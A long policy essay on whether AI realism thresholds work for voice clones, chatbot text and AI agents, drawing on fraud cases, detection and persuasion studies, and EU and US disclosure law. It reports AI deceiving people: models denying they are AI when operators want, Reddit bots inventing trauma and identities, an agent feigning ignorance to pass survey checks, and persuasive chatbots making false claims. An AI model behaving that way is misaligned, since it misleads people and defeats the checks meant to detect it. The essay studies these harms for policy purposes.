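In March 2019 the head of a British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its German parent. The caller wanted €220,000 sent to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and the company paid. The Wall Street Journal reported that year that the victim had recognised the boss's slight German accent and the melody of the voice. When the fraudsters rang again for a second payment, the victim refused because the promised reimbursement hadn't arrived and the call came from an Austrian number. The company's insurer attributed the voice to AI software, which is likely but not certain because nobody has published a recording.

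Voice-cloning software was much worse in 2019 than it is now. It could still have been good enough to fool someone over the phone, because a phone call hides many of the flaws in a cloned voice.

One reason is that a traditional phone line carries nothing above about 4 kHz, while a studio recording goes far higher. *SENTRY* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector and found that, in one set of recordings, the traces of synthesis were strongest between 8 and 11 kHz, a range that a traditional line discards. Many mobile calls now carry a wider range, though still less than a studio recording.

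Terblanche, Harrison and Gully (2021), in *Human spoofing detection performance on degraded speech*, tested how well people detect synthetic voices when the audio is poor. In clean audio, 165 listeners took the two weaker of three synthetic voices for human about 20% of the time. This rose to about 45% with restaurant noise in the background, and was similar over a simulated bad mobile line. In every condition, listeners took the best voice for human about as often as they did real speech. These systems are old, but the result is a problem for a realism threshold, because a voice that listeners can detect in the laboratory could still fool them on the phone. Detection software has a similar problem. *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) points out that a scammer's clip may pass through a loudspeaker and a phone network before anyone hears it, and the recordings researchers use to build detectors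 usually leave out these steps.

Calls can also be short, and Barrington and colleagues found that people judged shorter clips less accurately. They also found that people judged unscripted speech more accurately than scripted speech, and they suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. This seems sensible, although a frightened parent may not think of it.

Urgency and an expected caller also matter. Heiding, Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, gave 4,100 American adults a recording or transcript of a scam call. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply. The figure was 36.1% for a cloned-voice call from a supposed sister in distress, according to *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, a summary by the same team. That call differed from the others in story as well as voice, so the clone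 may not explain the increase. The figure for a human voice asking for a donation was 32.6%.

The caller's perceived persuasiveness predicted compliance better than how human the voice sounded. Participants identified 70% of the AI callers but recognised human callers as human only 24% to 46% of the time, so they judged most callers of both kinds to be AI. People might therefore also disbelieve a real relative who calls for help.

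The same researchers estimate that phone scams lose money when the callers are paid American wages, but earn $1 to $3 an hour with three of the six AI voice systems. If that is right, cheap voices may increase harm more than slightly better ones would.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft held back

In March 2024 OpenAI described Voice Engine, a model that could clone a voice from a 15-second sample. The company gave access to a small group of partners and held back a wider release, citing the potential for misuse in an election year. Partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. That June, Microsoft researchers announced VALL-E 2, which they said had reached "human parity" on standard tests. Microsoft said it had no plans to put the model in a product or open it to the public, and warned that people could use it to impersonate a speaker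 or fool voice identification.

Both decisions resemble a model-level realism threshold, where the safeguard is to withhold the model. But neither company said how realistic a model would have to be before it was withheld, and convincing voice clones were already on sale. Barrington and colleagues note that ElevenLabs offered instant cloning for as little as $5 a month.

Both companies have since sold voice cloning to approved customers. For a custom voice, OpenAI requires a recording of the speaker reading a set consent phrase, as well as the sample to be cloned. Microsoft also requires a recorded statement from the speaker for Azure's "personal voice". Both companies came to rely on permission and vetting, even as synthetic voices improved.

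Microsoft had more trouble with VibeVoice, a speech generator it released in August 2025 for anyone to download for free. Within weeks it removed the code, saying people had used the tool in ways it hadn't intended. Other people had already made copies and could have removed any consent check from them.

### Consent checks and blocked voices

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, examined six cloning services in 2025. It easily cloned a voice from publicly available audio with four of them: ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify. These four only asked users to confirm, typically by ticking a box, that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript asked for a recording of the speaker reading a consent statement. Resemble AI asked for audio recorded on the spot, but the testers got round this by playing a recording from a computer. The services may have changed since.

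A spoken statement of consent is much stronger than a tick-box, because a scammer with only a few clips of the sister from social media has no recording of her agreeing to anything. The service can compare the voice in the statement with the voice in the sample. However, the scammer could clone the sister's voice with a careless service and have the clone read the statement to a careful one. Malinka and colleagues' results show that a clone can pass this kind of voice-matching test, so a good consent check also has to test whether the speaker is human.

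Some developers also block particular voices by comparing each uploaded sample with a list of protected people and refusing close matches. OpenAI proposed such a list when it announced Voice Engine, and ElevenLabs began blocking some political candidates in 2024. But when the Center for Countering Digital Hate tried six cloning tools on well-known politicians that year, it got convincing clips in about 80% of 240 attempts.

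A blocklist depends on likeness, so it would stop a tinny clone of the senator as well as a perfect one. It would also stop a satirist, and perhaps an ordinary person who sounds like the senator. It wouldn't protect the sister, who isn't famous enough to be on it. Consent checks cover everyone, so they are more useful against family scams. The digital-replica laws described earlier also depend mainly on permission.

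### The robocall ruling

American law on automated calls applies the same rules to an obviously robotic voice as to a flawless clone. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Callers who use them generally need the recipient's prior consent. Without it, the recipient can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

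This rule is easy to apply, since nobody has to run a listening test. It also fits the harm, because an unwanted automated call is a nuisance whether or not the voice is convincing. But it exempts some calls, including a limited number of political calls to home landlines, and it doesn't cover a human mimic who makes the call personally. In 2025 the Supreme Court also held that trial courts needn't follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law, so a judge could disagree with the FCC about AI voices.

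The FCC issued the ruling weeks after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, had paid a magician $150 to make the audio with ElevenLabs. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from, an offence that doesn't depend on the voice. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, paid $1 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

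### When a better clone is the aim

Some users need a cloned voice to be realistic. People who have lost their speech can talk through a device, and a clone lets the device sound like them. Doctors in Rhode Island used Voice Engine to do this for a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour, working from a video the patient had recorded for a school project. A threshold that kept clones slightly artificial would have made the result worse for the patient without protecting anyone.

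Clones can also be clearer than the original. PsyPost's *AI voice clones are easier to understand in noisy environments* describes an experiment in which listeners understood human voices with 54.1% accuracy against background noise, and clones with accuracy 13.4 points higher. But clarity and likeness can conflict. The Acoustical Society of America's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* describes a test with 12 speakers in which the clones poorly copied the voices of the six who had a voice disorder. Some patients would welcome the difference, while others might feel that the device had given them somebody else's voice.

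Consent rules suit these patients better than a realism threshold does, because they are asking for their own voices. But a service that requires patients to read a consent statement aloud would turn away those who can no longer speak, who need it most. It could avoid this by also accepting written consent and having a doctor or relative confirm the patient's identity.

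## What could a realism threshold mean for text?

A realism threshold has little to measure in text, because a synthetic sentence is a real sentence. A generated photograph of a senator taking an envelope of cash imitates a photograph that nobody took, but the sentence "The senator took the cash" is the same whether a person or a model wrote it. People do still mistake generated text for a human's writing, the words of a particular person, or a genuine document such as a court ruling. But a chatbot can also change people's minds when they know it is a chatbot.

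### Passing as human

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people could tell it from a human in written conversation. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this test on several language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each questioner chatted with a human and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then had to pick the human.

UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that questioners picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time when the models were instructed to play a persona. Without the persona, the figures fell to 36% and 38%. Questioners picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-4o. The models also passed a repeat of the test with 15-minute conversations. The results appeared in a journal in May 2026, but most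 of the models are older. *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that GPT-5 also passed a version of the test.

The persona was an introverted, nerdy student who liked internet culture, and any user could write something similar. GPT-4.5 passes or fails depending on its instructions, so a model-level threshold would have to specify the instructions as well as the model.

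GPT-4.5's score also exposes an oddity in defining realism by detection. Questioners who were guessing would have picked the model as the human 50% of the time. They picked it 73% of the time, which means they could tell the two apart but usually mistook the model for the human. Read strictly, a rule for text "indistinguishable" from human writing would therefore exempt GPT-4.5.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could pick out the human in 557 pairs of these conversations. The original questioners had done so in 55% of the pairs, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, did so in up to 89%. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, was right 96% of the time when the AI had no persona and 59% when it had one. Human accuracy fell from 69% to 40%. GPTZero remained accurate with personas but scored only 59% against ELIZA, which Opus recognised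 every time. GPTZero seems to detect the statistical habits of modern language models rather than how human a text seems to a reader.

Diel and colleagues' meta-analysis found that people detect AI-generated text of all kinds with an average accuracy of 52%, but some readers do far better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired people to judge whether AI had written each of 300 non-fiction articles. The majority vote of five frequent users of language models was wrong on only one article, even though some of the AI text had been paraphrased to disguise it. These five had no special training and relied heavily on particular words.

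The models in that test date from 2024, and newer ones may have lost some of those habits. Still, readers differ greatly in how well they spot generated text, so the same article could count as highly realistic for most of the public and as an obvious fake for a teacher who reads chatbot prose every day.

### Passing as somebody's words

A false quotation has to sound like the person it names, which is the closest text comes to a likeness. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people spot fabricated speeches with and without the speaker's face and voice. It used 32 short speeches attributed to Joe Biden or Donald Trump, half of them fabricated, and presented each at random as a transcript, an audio recording or a video. In the first experiment, participants knew that half were fake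 and learned the right answer after each one. The researchers ran this experiment twice, once with recruited participants and once with people who had found the experiment's website themselves.

| Format | Accuracy of 501 recruited participants | Accuracy of 41,313 website visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% |
| Silent video | 64%, or 69% with subtitles | 65% |
| Audio | 81% | 74% |
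| Video with sound | 86%, or 85% with subtitles | 83%, or 82% with subtitles |

People could judge fairly well how a president would speak, but not what he would say. The website visitors did worse than chance on transcripts, so some of the invented speeches must have seemed more like Biden or Trump than some of the real ones.

The other experiments tested whether this pattern depended on the set-up:

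- **Better voices.** With 302 new participants, accuracy on deepfake videos was 83% when an actor supplied the voice and 72% when the voice was synthetic.
- **More or fewer fakes.** Among 1,006 people, some saw 20% fakes and others 80%. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly, and video with sound again beat transcripts, by about 15 percentage points.
- **Real footage with a false voice.** In a test with 206 people, half the clips had an actor's voice. Participants said "actor" for 55% of the audio clips but only 45% of the videos, so genuine footage made any voice more believable.
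- **No mention of fakes.** The researchers asked 200 people simply what came to mind, and counted how many raised suspicions.

The last experiment is the closest to ordinary reading. Participants voiced suspicion about 32% of the fabricated videos with sound and 6% of the real ones, a d′ of about 1.1. The figures were 13% and 9% for audio and only 7% and 5% for transcripts, a d′ of about 0.2 in both cases.

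These results reverse the usual ranking of media by realism. If realism means how hard an output is to tell from the real thing, a typed transcript is more realistic than a deepfake video of the same speech. A rule based on that measure would restrict the transcript first, even though anyone can type one without a generative model.

The result partly depends on the quality of the deepfakes. Groh and colleagues used lip-syncing and face-swapping software that left traces in the sound and picture, and the drop from 83% to 72% shows the effect of fainter traces. Viewers of a perfect deepfake would have only the words to judge by, like readers of a transcript. The video would also be more persuasive evidence than a transcript that the speech took place, since Wittenberg and colleagues found that people believe video more readily than text.

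### Passing as a genuine document

In 2023, lawyers suing the airline Avianca in New York filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The case names and quotations looked right, and an experienced lawyer believed them. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, and the judge fined the opposing lawyers and their firm $5,000.

Readers had little chance of catching these fakes from the prose, because an invented citation looks like a real one. Looking up the cases exposed them immediately. The authenticity of a ruling, a contract or a bank letter depends on whether the supposed source issued it, which the source can usually confirm. A safeguard could require a chatbot to check citations against a database, which would help no matter how much the text sounded like a lawyer's.

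### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The researchers compared how much different models, instructions and training methods changed those ratings.

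| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 41% to 52% more |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 27% more |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but with different final training | 3.5 points more |
| Ten times as much computing power in the main training | 1.6 points more |
| Information about the user | 0.4 points more |

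The models persuaded mainly by producing a lot of checkable claims. Storytelling and appeals to the user's moral values worked less well.

Many of the extra claims were false. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

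False claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told a version of Llama to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 factual claims in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones. The false claims still mislead people, even if nobody intended them to.

A year later, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, but the AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did. Coaching based on the AI's tactics narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

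The researchers then made the AI write at a debater's pace, with about 50 words a message instead of nearly 300 and a delay of a minute and a half. Participants, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person, rated the slower AI 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale. It was also 4.2 points less persuasive, about the same as the coached debaters. A threshold based on passing as human would therefore have restricted the slower AI more tightly, even though it was less persuasive.

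People were also bad at noticing when a persuader misinformed them. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied. How much a chatbot can deceive people therefore depends heavily on whether its claims are true, which can't be judged from its tone.

The AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. In a separate test, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised more than three times as much extra money as professional canvassers did, but people who had talked to it were no more generous about four and a half months later. All these participants were also paid to take part, and few voters would volunteer for 14 minutes of argument about housing policy.

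### Does it help to know that an AI is writing?

Labeling a text as AI-written usually makes little difference to how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy and attributed it to an AI, a human expert or nobody. The arguments raised support for the policy by 9.7 points on average, with no significant difference between the labels. Among readers who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the text and 31% thought an AI had.

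Earlier findings were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the research, describes one experiment in which people judged identical arguments less persuasive when labeled as AI-generated. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the source less competent but were just as willing to use or share the advice.

An AI label may be redundant in conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults chat with an AI that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. At least 98% of participants knew it was an AI, even in the group with no label. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 94% of participants recognised an AI adviser as AI. They also mistook 53% of the human advisers for AI, but this made no difference to how often the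 humans persuaded them.

Telling people what the AI is trying to do can work much better.

| Experiment | What people learned | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote the message | No significant change |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | They were talking to an AI | No meaningful change (13.1 points, against 12.6 with no label) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The AI had instructions to persuade them and to hide that aim | About half (6.3 points) |
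| Orchinik and Rand | An AI can have instructions to persuade and may select its facts | About half |
| *Just the Facts* | The AI would try to persuade them | No detectable change |

The last two results seem to conflict. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested their warning on 3,208 Americans who discussed politics with an AI. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories, and estimated at least a 97% probability that half or more of the effect remained when the AI's aim was openly announced.

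The difference in topic probably explains much of the difference in results. There are reasonable arguments on both sides of a housing policy, so a reader who knows the AI is arguing for one side has good reason to discount what it says. Evidence against a conspiracy theory remains good evidence whatever the speaker's motive. If that is right, disclosing an AI's purpose weakens one-sided advocacy more than sound correction, which is roughly what a regulator would want. But no experiment has compared the two directly, and people may stop noticing a warning they see every day.

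### Rules that ignore how the text reads

The EU's AI Act has a separate labelling rule for text. Since 2 August 2026, organisations that publish AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on matters of public interest have had to disclose its origin. The rule doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone has editorial responsibility for it.

Suppose a town council asks a chatbot to summarise a flood-defence plan and posts the result without reading it. Under the Act, the council must label the summary, unless an official checks it first and the council accepts editorial responsibility. This rule applies whether the summary is stilted or fluent, so nobody has to judge whether readers would take it for human writing. For images, by contrast, the Act's test is whether the content would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

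The exemption makes sense if the aim is accountability, because readers know whom to blame for mistakes, but it does less for accuracy. An editor could approve a false AI-written story about the senator and publish it without a label, leaving the senator to sue for defamation. Given the results of Gallegos and colleagues, even a label might not have made the story less convincing.

The Act also requires companies that supply chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that this addresses the wrong question and suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political adverts, which require advertisers to name the sponsor. A campaign's chatbot would then disclose its purpose and instructions. They acknowledge that a campaign could misreport these, so they want the disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

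### Thresholds for manipulation

The nearest equivalent to a model-level realism threshold for text is a manipulation threshold, which requires a developer to add safeguards once a model can change people's beliefs or behaviour to a certain degree. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced one in its framework for severe risks in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts".

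The company's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes tests on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. Researchers record participants' attitudes, assign each participant to an AI conversation or a comparison without AI, then measure attitudes again, along with decisions that have real stakes. They measure efficacy (how much the model changes people's attitudes and decisions) and propensity (how often it uses manipulative tactics).

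The second measure, propensity, is needed because an AI that talks someone out of a conspiracy theory also changes beliefs substantially. A threshold based on efficacy alone would not distinguish it from an AI that spreads propaganda. But propensity is harder to score, since researchers have to decide which tactics are manipulative, and a chatbot can mislead people by calmly citing false statistics.

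Google DeepMind (2026) still described the threshold as "exploratory" in March. Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April, keeps harmful manipulation among the misuse risks, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes some of the changes but objects that the company still relies mostly on its own judgement.

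The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models also names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most powerful models must assess. Its description of this risk covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, and mentions long conversations and influence that people can't detect. The code sets no numerical limit, so each company decides what level of risk is acceptable. Signing is voluntary, and while Google and OpenAI signed, Meta refused.

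OpenAI had meanwhile moved in the other direction. Its first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four severe risks, with the highest level describing a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o's text as a medium risk, by a narrow margin. In April 2025 it dropped the category. The framework now covers only risks that meet certain criteria, including that the harm is severe, measurable, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It still wasn't tracking persuasion under the framework when it released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026.

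Critics told Fortune this was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, pointed to the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute argued that OpenAI had overlooked people who are easier to influence, such as children.

The later experiments give each side some support. Models now beat champion debaters, so the critics were right about the trend. But an effect that shrinks to two points within a year falls far short of convincing almost anyone to act against their own interests, and it is reasonable not to rank it with biological weapons. The main loss is of information that let outsiders follow the trend. OpenAI used to publish persuasion tests with its new models, including whether one could talk another AI into handing over money. As a signatory of the EU code, OpenAI still has to assess manipulation for its most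 powerful models, but the code doesn't require it to publish the full results.

Thresholds on the largest models would also miss some persuasive ones. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues paired a small version of Llama that anyone can download with a second model, which chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

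## What could a realism threshold mean for AI agents?

A realism threshold works poorly for AI agents, because an agent can deceive someone through a long series of messages even if each message would pass a check on its own. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by sending messages, making calls or using websites. It can look a person up, chat with them for a week, and then get them to make a payment or sign a form. Rules that require agents to disclose what they are and whom they act for address this deception more directly, but they can reduce users' privacy.

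### A week of friendly messages

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals befriend strangers by text over weeks or months and then steer them into fake cryptocurrency investments. Gangs in South-East Asia run these scams with thousands of workers, many of them trafficked. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust.

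All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate and polish messages or draft replies. At least three-quarters also described synthetic media, such as face-swapping in short video calls that reassure a victim. The calls last a few minutes and the rest of the deception is weeks of text, so a realism threshold for video would affect only a small part of it.

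Nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. Trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI, and gangs left the final request for money to senior staff. But an agent may already be able to build a victim's trust. Gressel and colleagues had 22 people chat on WhatsApp for seven days with two partners, one human and one AI, and let them believe that both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants and the human 18%.

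Those percentages represent ten and four people, respectively, and the AI and human partners recommended different apps. The result shows that an agent can keep up a false identity for a week with people who don't expect an AI. It doesn't show that AI outperforms a professional scammer, because the human partners were university staff with six hours' training. A few participants had doubts, usually because their partner seemed to know so much.

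Gressel and colleagues also ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular content filters, which flagged none of them. The conversations looked like ordinary friendship. Scoring each message for realism wouldn't help, because a question like "How did your interview go?" is harmless by itself. A filter would have to track the whole conversation and detect that it was heading toward a scam, which means monitoring weeks of private chat.

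### The covert experiment on Reddit

People on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView post opinions for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written replies there. The team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers replies to 1,061 posts, or 478 after excluding posts that had since disappeared from the forum.

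| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI that also had a profile of the poster, inferred from earlier posts | 18.0% |
| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% |
| AI trained on past replies that had earned deltas | 9.0% |
| Ordinary human replies | 2.7% |

The human figure is a weak benchmark because it covers everyone who replied, including people who put in little effort, whereas the team generated 16 drafts for each AI reply and had another AI choose the best. Personal data made almost no difference. The version trained to match the forum's style and norms did worst of the three AI versions. It ran on a different mix of models, so style may not be the reason, but the result doesn't support the idea that an agent becomes more persuasive by writing more like the people around it.

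According to the team, no user ever suggested that AI had written the comments. The comments also contained false life stories. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of them after the forum's moderators released them. The AI claimed a false identity, such as a profession or a background, in 42.9% of these comments and appealed to personal experience it did not have in 64.7%. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

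The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it. They said disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, because it manipulated people without their consent. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that users would stop trusting that they were talking to people. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone.

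The researchers had a point about secrecy, since a downloaded copy can't show whether an AI changes minds in a live debate. But they could have hidden who wrote the replies without letting the AI invent trauma. Telling it to make no claims about its own life would also have given a cleaner test of its arguments. The university formally warned the lead researcher. It initially resisted calls to block publication, but later told 404 Media that the results would stay unpublished (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

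### Phishing that uses personal details

Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password, and spear phishing tailors the email to its target. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent each of 101 volunteers, who expected targeted marketing, one of four kinds of email. When AI researched and wrote the emails by itself, 54% of recipients clicked, the same as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. But each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the AI emails could be nearly 20 points higher or lower.

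*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on 7,741 university staff, run as part of the university's security training.

| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a human | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |

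The generic emails did about equally well whether a human or an AI wrote them, but personal details made a clear difference. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by AI almost triples the click rate. That probably overstates the effect, because most of the generic emails went to staff with no public information online, who may behave differently. Among staff with a public profile, about 6% clicked on generic emails, so a fairer estimate is that personalisation slightly less than doubles the click rate.

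Staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably made the click rates lower than in a real attack, but the university also let the emails past its spam filter, which probably made them higher. A click also doesn't mean that anything was stolen.

AI's low cost may matter more than its skill. The human expert spent about seven minutes on each email, or roughly half an hour per click, while the AI emails cost about three cents each, or around 30 cents per click. A criminal who can send thousands of emails doesn't need them to be as good as a human's. Ratings of 35 AI-written emails in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) suggest that emails seem less suspicious when they are more personal and their sender is more credible. Both qualities depend on facts about the recipient's life, which a measure of how human the prose sounds would miss.

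### AI respondents in surveys

Some agents deceive researchers. Many academic studies and opinion polls pay people to answer questions online, and an agent could collect the money. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that took surveys as an invented person with a set age, income and education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. When a question asked humans to type one number and AI systems another, it gave the human answer every time.

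The agent passed as human partly by appearing to know less than it did. When asked for US state capitals, it got 95.5% right while posing as someone with a postgraduate degree and 30.0% right while posing as someone who hadn't finished high school. A test that looks for superhuman ability would catch only agents careless enough to reveal what they know.

Westwood showed that such an agent could work but didn't measure how many are in use. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried to count them in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They chose five tests that 97.6% of people passed when surveyed in person, then ran them on seven online platforms. The share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in answers or got help from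 a chatbot.

A study funded by Prolific found much less AI. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of those from Mechanical Turk. Prolific has an obvious interest in that result, and Westwood objected that outsiders can't check its detection tool. Both studies still found that the problem varies greatly between platforms and is by far the worst on Mechanical Turk.

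Zhang and colleagues' most effective test for detecting AI agents in surveys measured how respondents typed. Agents entered text too fast, too evenly or with too few keystrokes. Another test hid instructions in transparent text that only software would read. Neither test depended on whether the answers sounded human. An expert who knew all the tests in advance built an agent that was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. Safeguards that can't prevent deception can therefore still work by making it unprofitable.

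### When is it obvious that you are talking to an AI?

Since August 2026, the EU has required suppliers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. That exception is a kind of realism threshold, because suppliers have to disclose that an agent is an AI if it could pass for a person, but not if it is plainly artificial.

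The European Commission's guidelines treat a human-sounding voice, a human profile picture and natural speech or writing as signs that it is less obvious to people that they are dealing with an AI. They limit the exception for obvious AI to cases with "almost no doubt left". It isn't enough that most people know chatbots exist. As with deep fakes, the supplier also has to consider people who are easily misled.

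An agent's email almost never qualifies for the exception, because text alone gives the reader few clues that it came from an AI. The Commission suggests an AI label at the top. The agent also has to disclose the person it is acting for, which a reader couldn't learn from a visible flaw or robotic tone. A supplier that can't predict whom the agent will write to should build it to identify itself whenever a human is reasonably likely to read the message. The duty doesn't apply if the user properly reviews the email and sends it personally, even if the wording stays the same.

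A clinic's AI phone assistant should say that it is an AI at the start of the call, and a long call may need reminders. An assistant could in theory sound so mechanical that nobody would mistake it for a person, but the clinic's supplier would be unwise to rely on sound alone, because the line serves the general public, including patients who are confused or hard of hearing.

A character in a single-player game can be exempt from labeling even if its face and conversation are completely lifelike, because the player knows that nobody else is in the game. The same character would probably need a label in an online world with human players, where players could mistake it for a person. In practice, the exception depends at least as much on the setting as on how human the agent seems.

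The guidelines require an AI system to disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. Criminals will ignore this duty, but it could still make mainstream products harder to misuse. Before it took effect, Gressel and colleagues found that systems from all the major suppliers would deny being AI if their operator wanted them to. In Westwood's test, seven of nine other models also passed themselves off as human. A supplier that fixed this would remove one of a scammer's easier options, though anyone can still run a freely downloadable model without the safeguard.

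The duty might not have stopped the Reddit experiment, because the AI Act excludes systems built and used solely for scientific research and leaves them to research ethics and other laws.

### Bot laws in California and New York

California's bot law, in force since 2019, depends on intent. It prohibits using an automated online account to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about a message's content and encourage a sale or influence a vote. Operators can avoid liability by clearly disclosing that the account is a bot. The law applies to both crude and convincing bots, but it leaves out much deception. The Reddit accounts mostly argued about opinions and sold nothing, so the law probably would not have covered them even when they lied to Californians.

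Newer laws deal with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. California's, in force since January 2026, sets a realism threshold for adults by requiring a notice if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking that the chatbot is human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI in any case and remind the user at least every three hours. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires a notice at the start and every three hours for users of any age, however artificial the companion seems.

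| Agent | EU AI Act | California's bot law | California's companion law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails a stranger to haggle over a used car | Must disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for | Probably not covered, because the law concerns public-facing sites and apps | Not covered |
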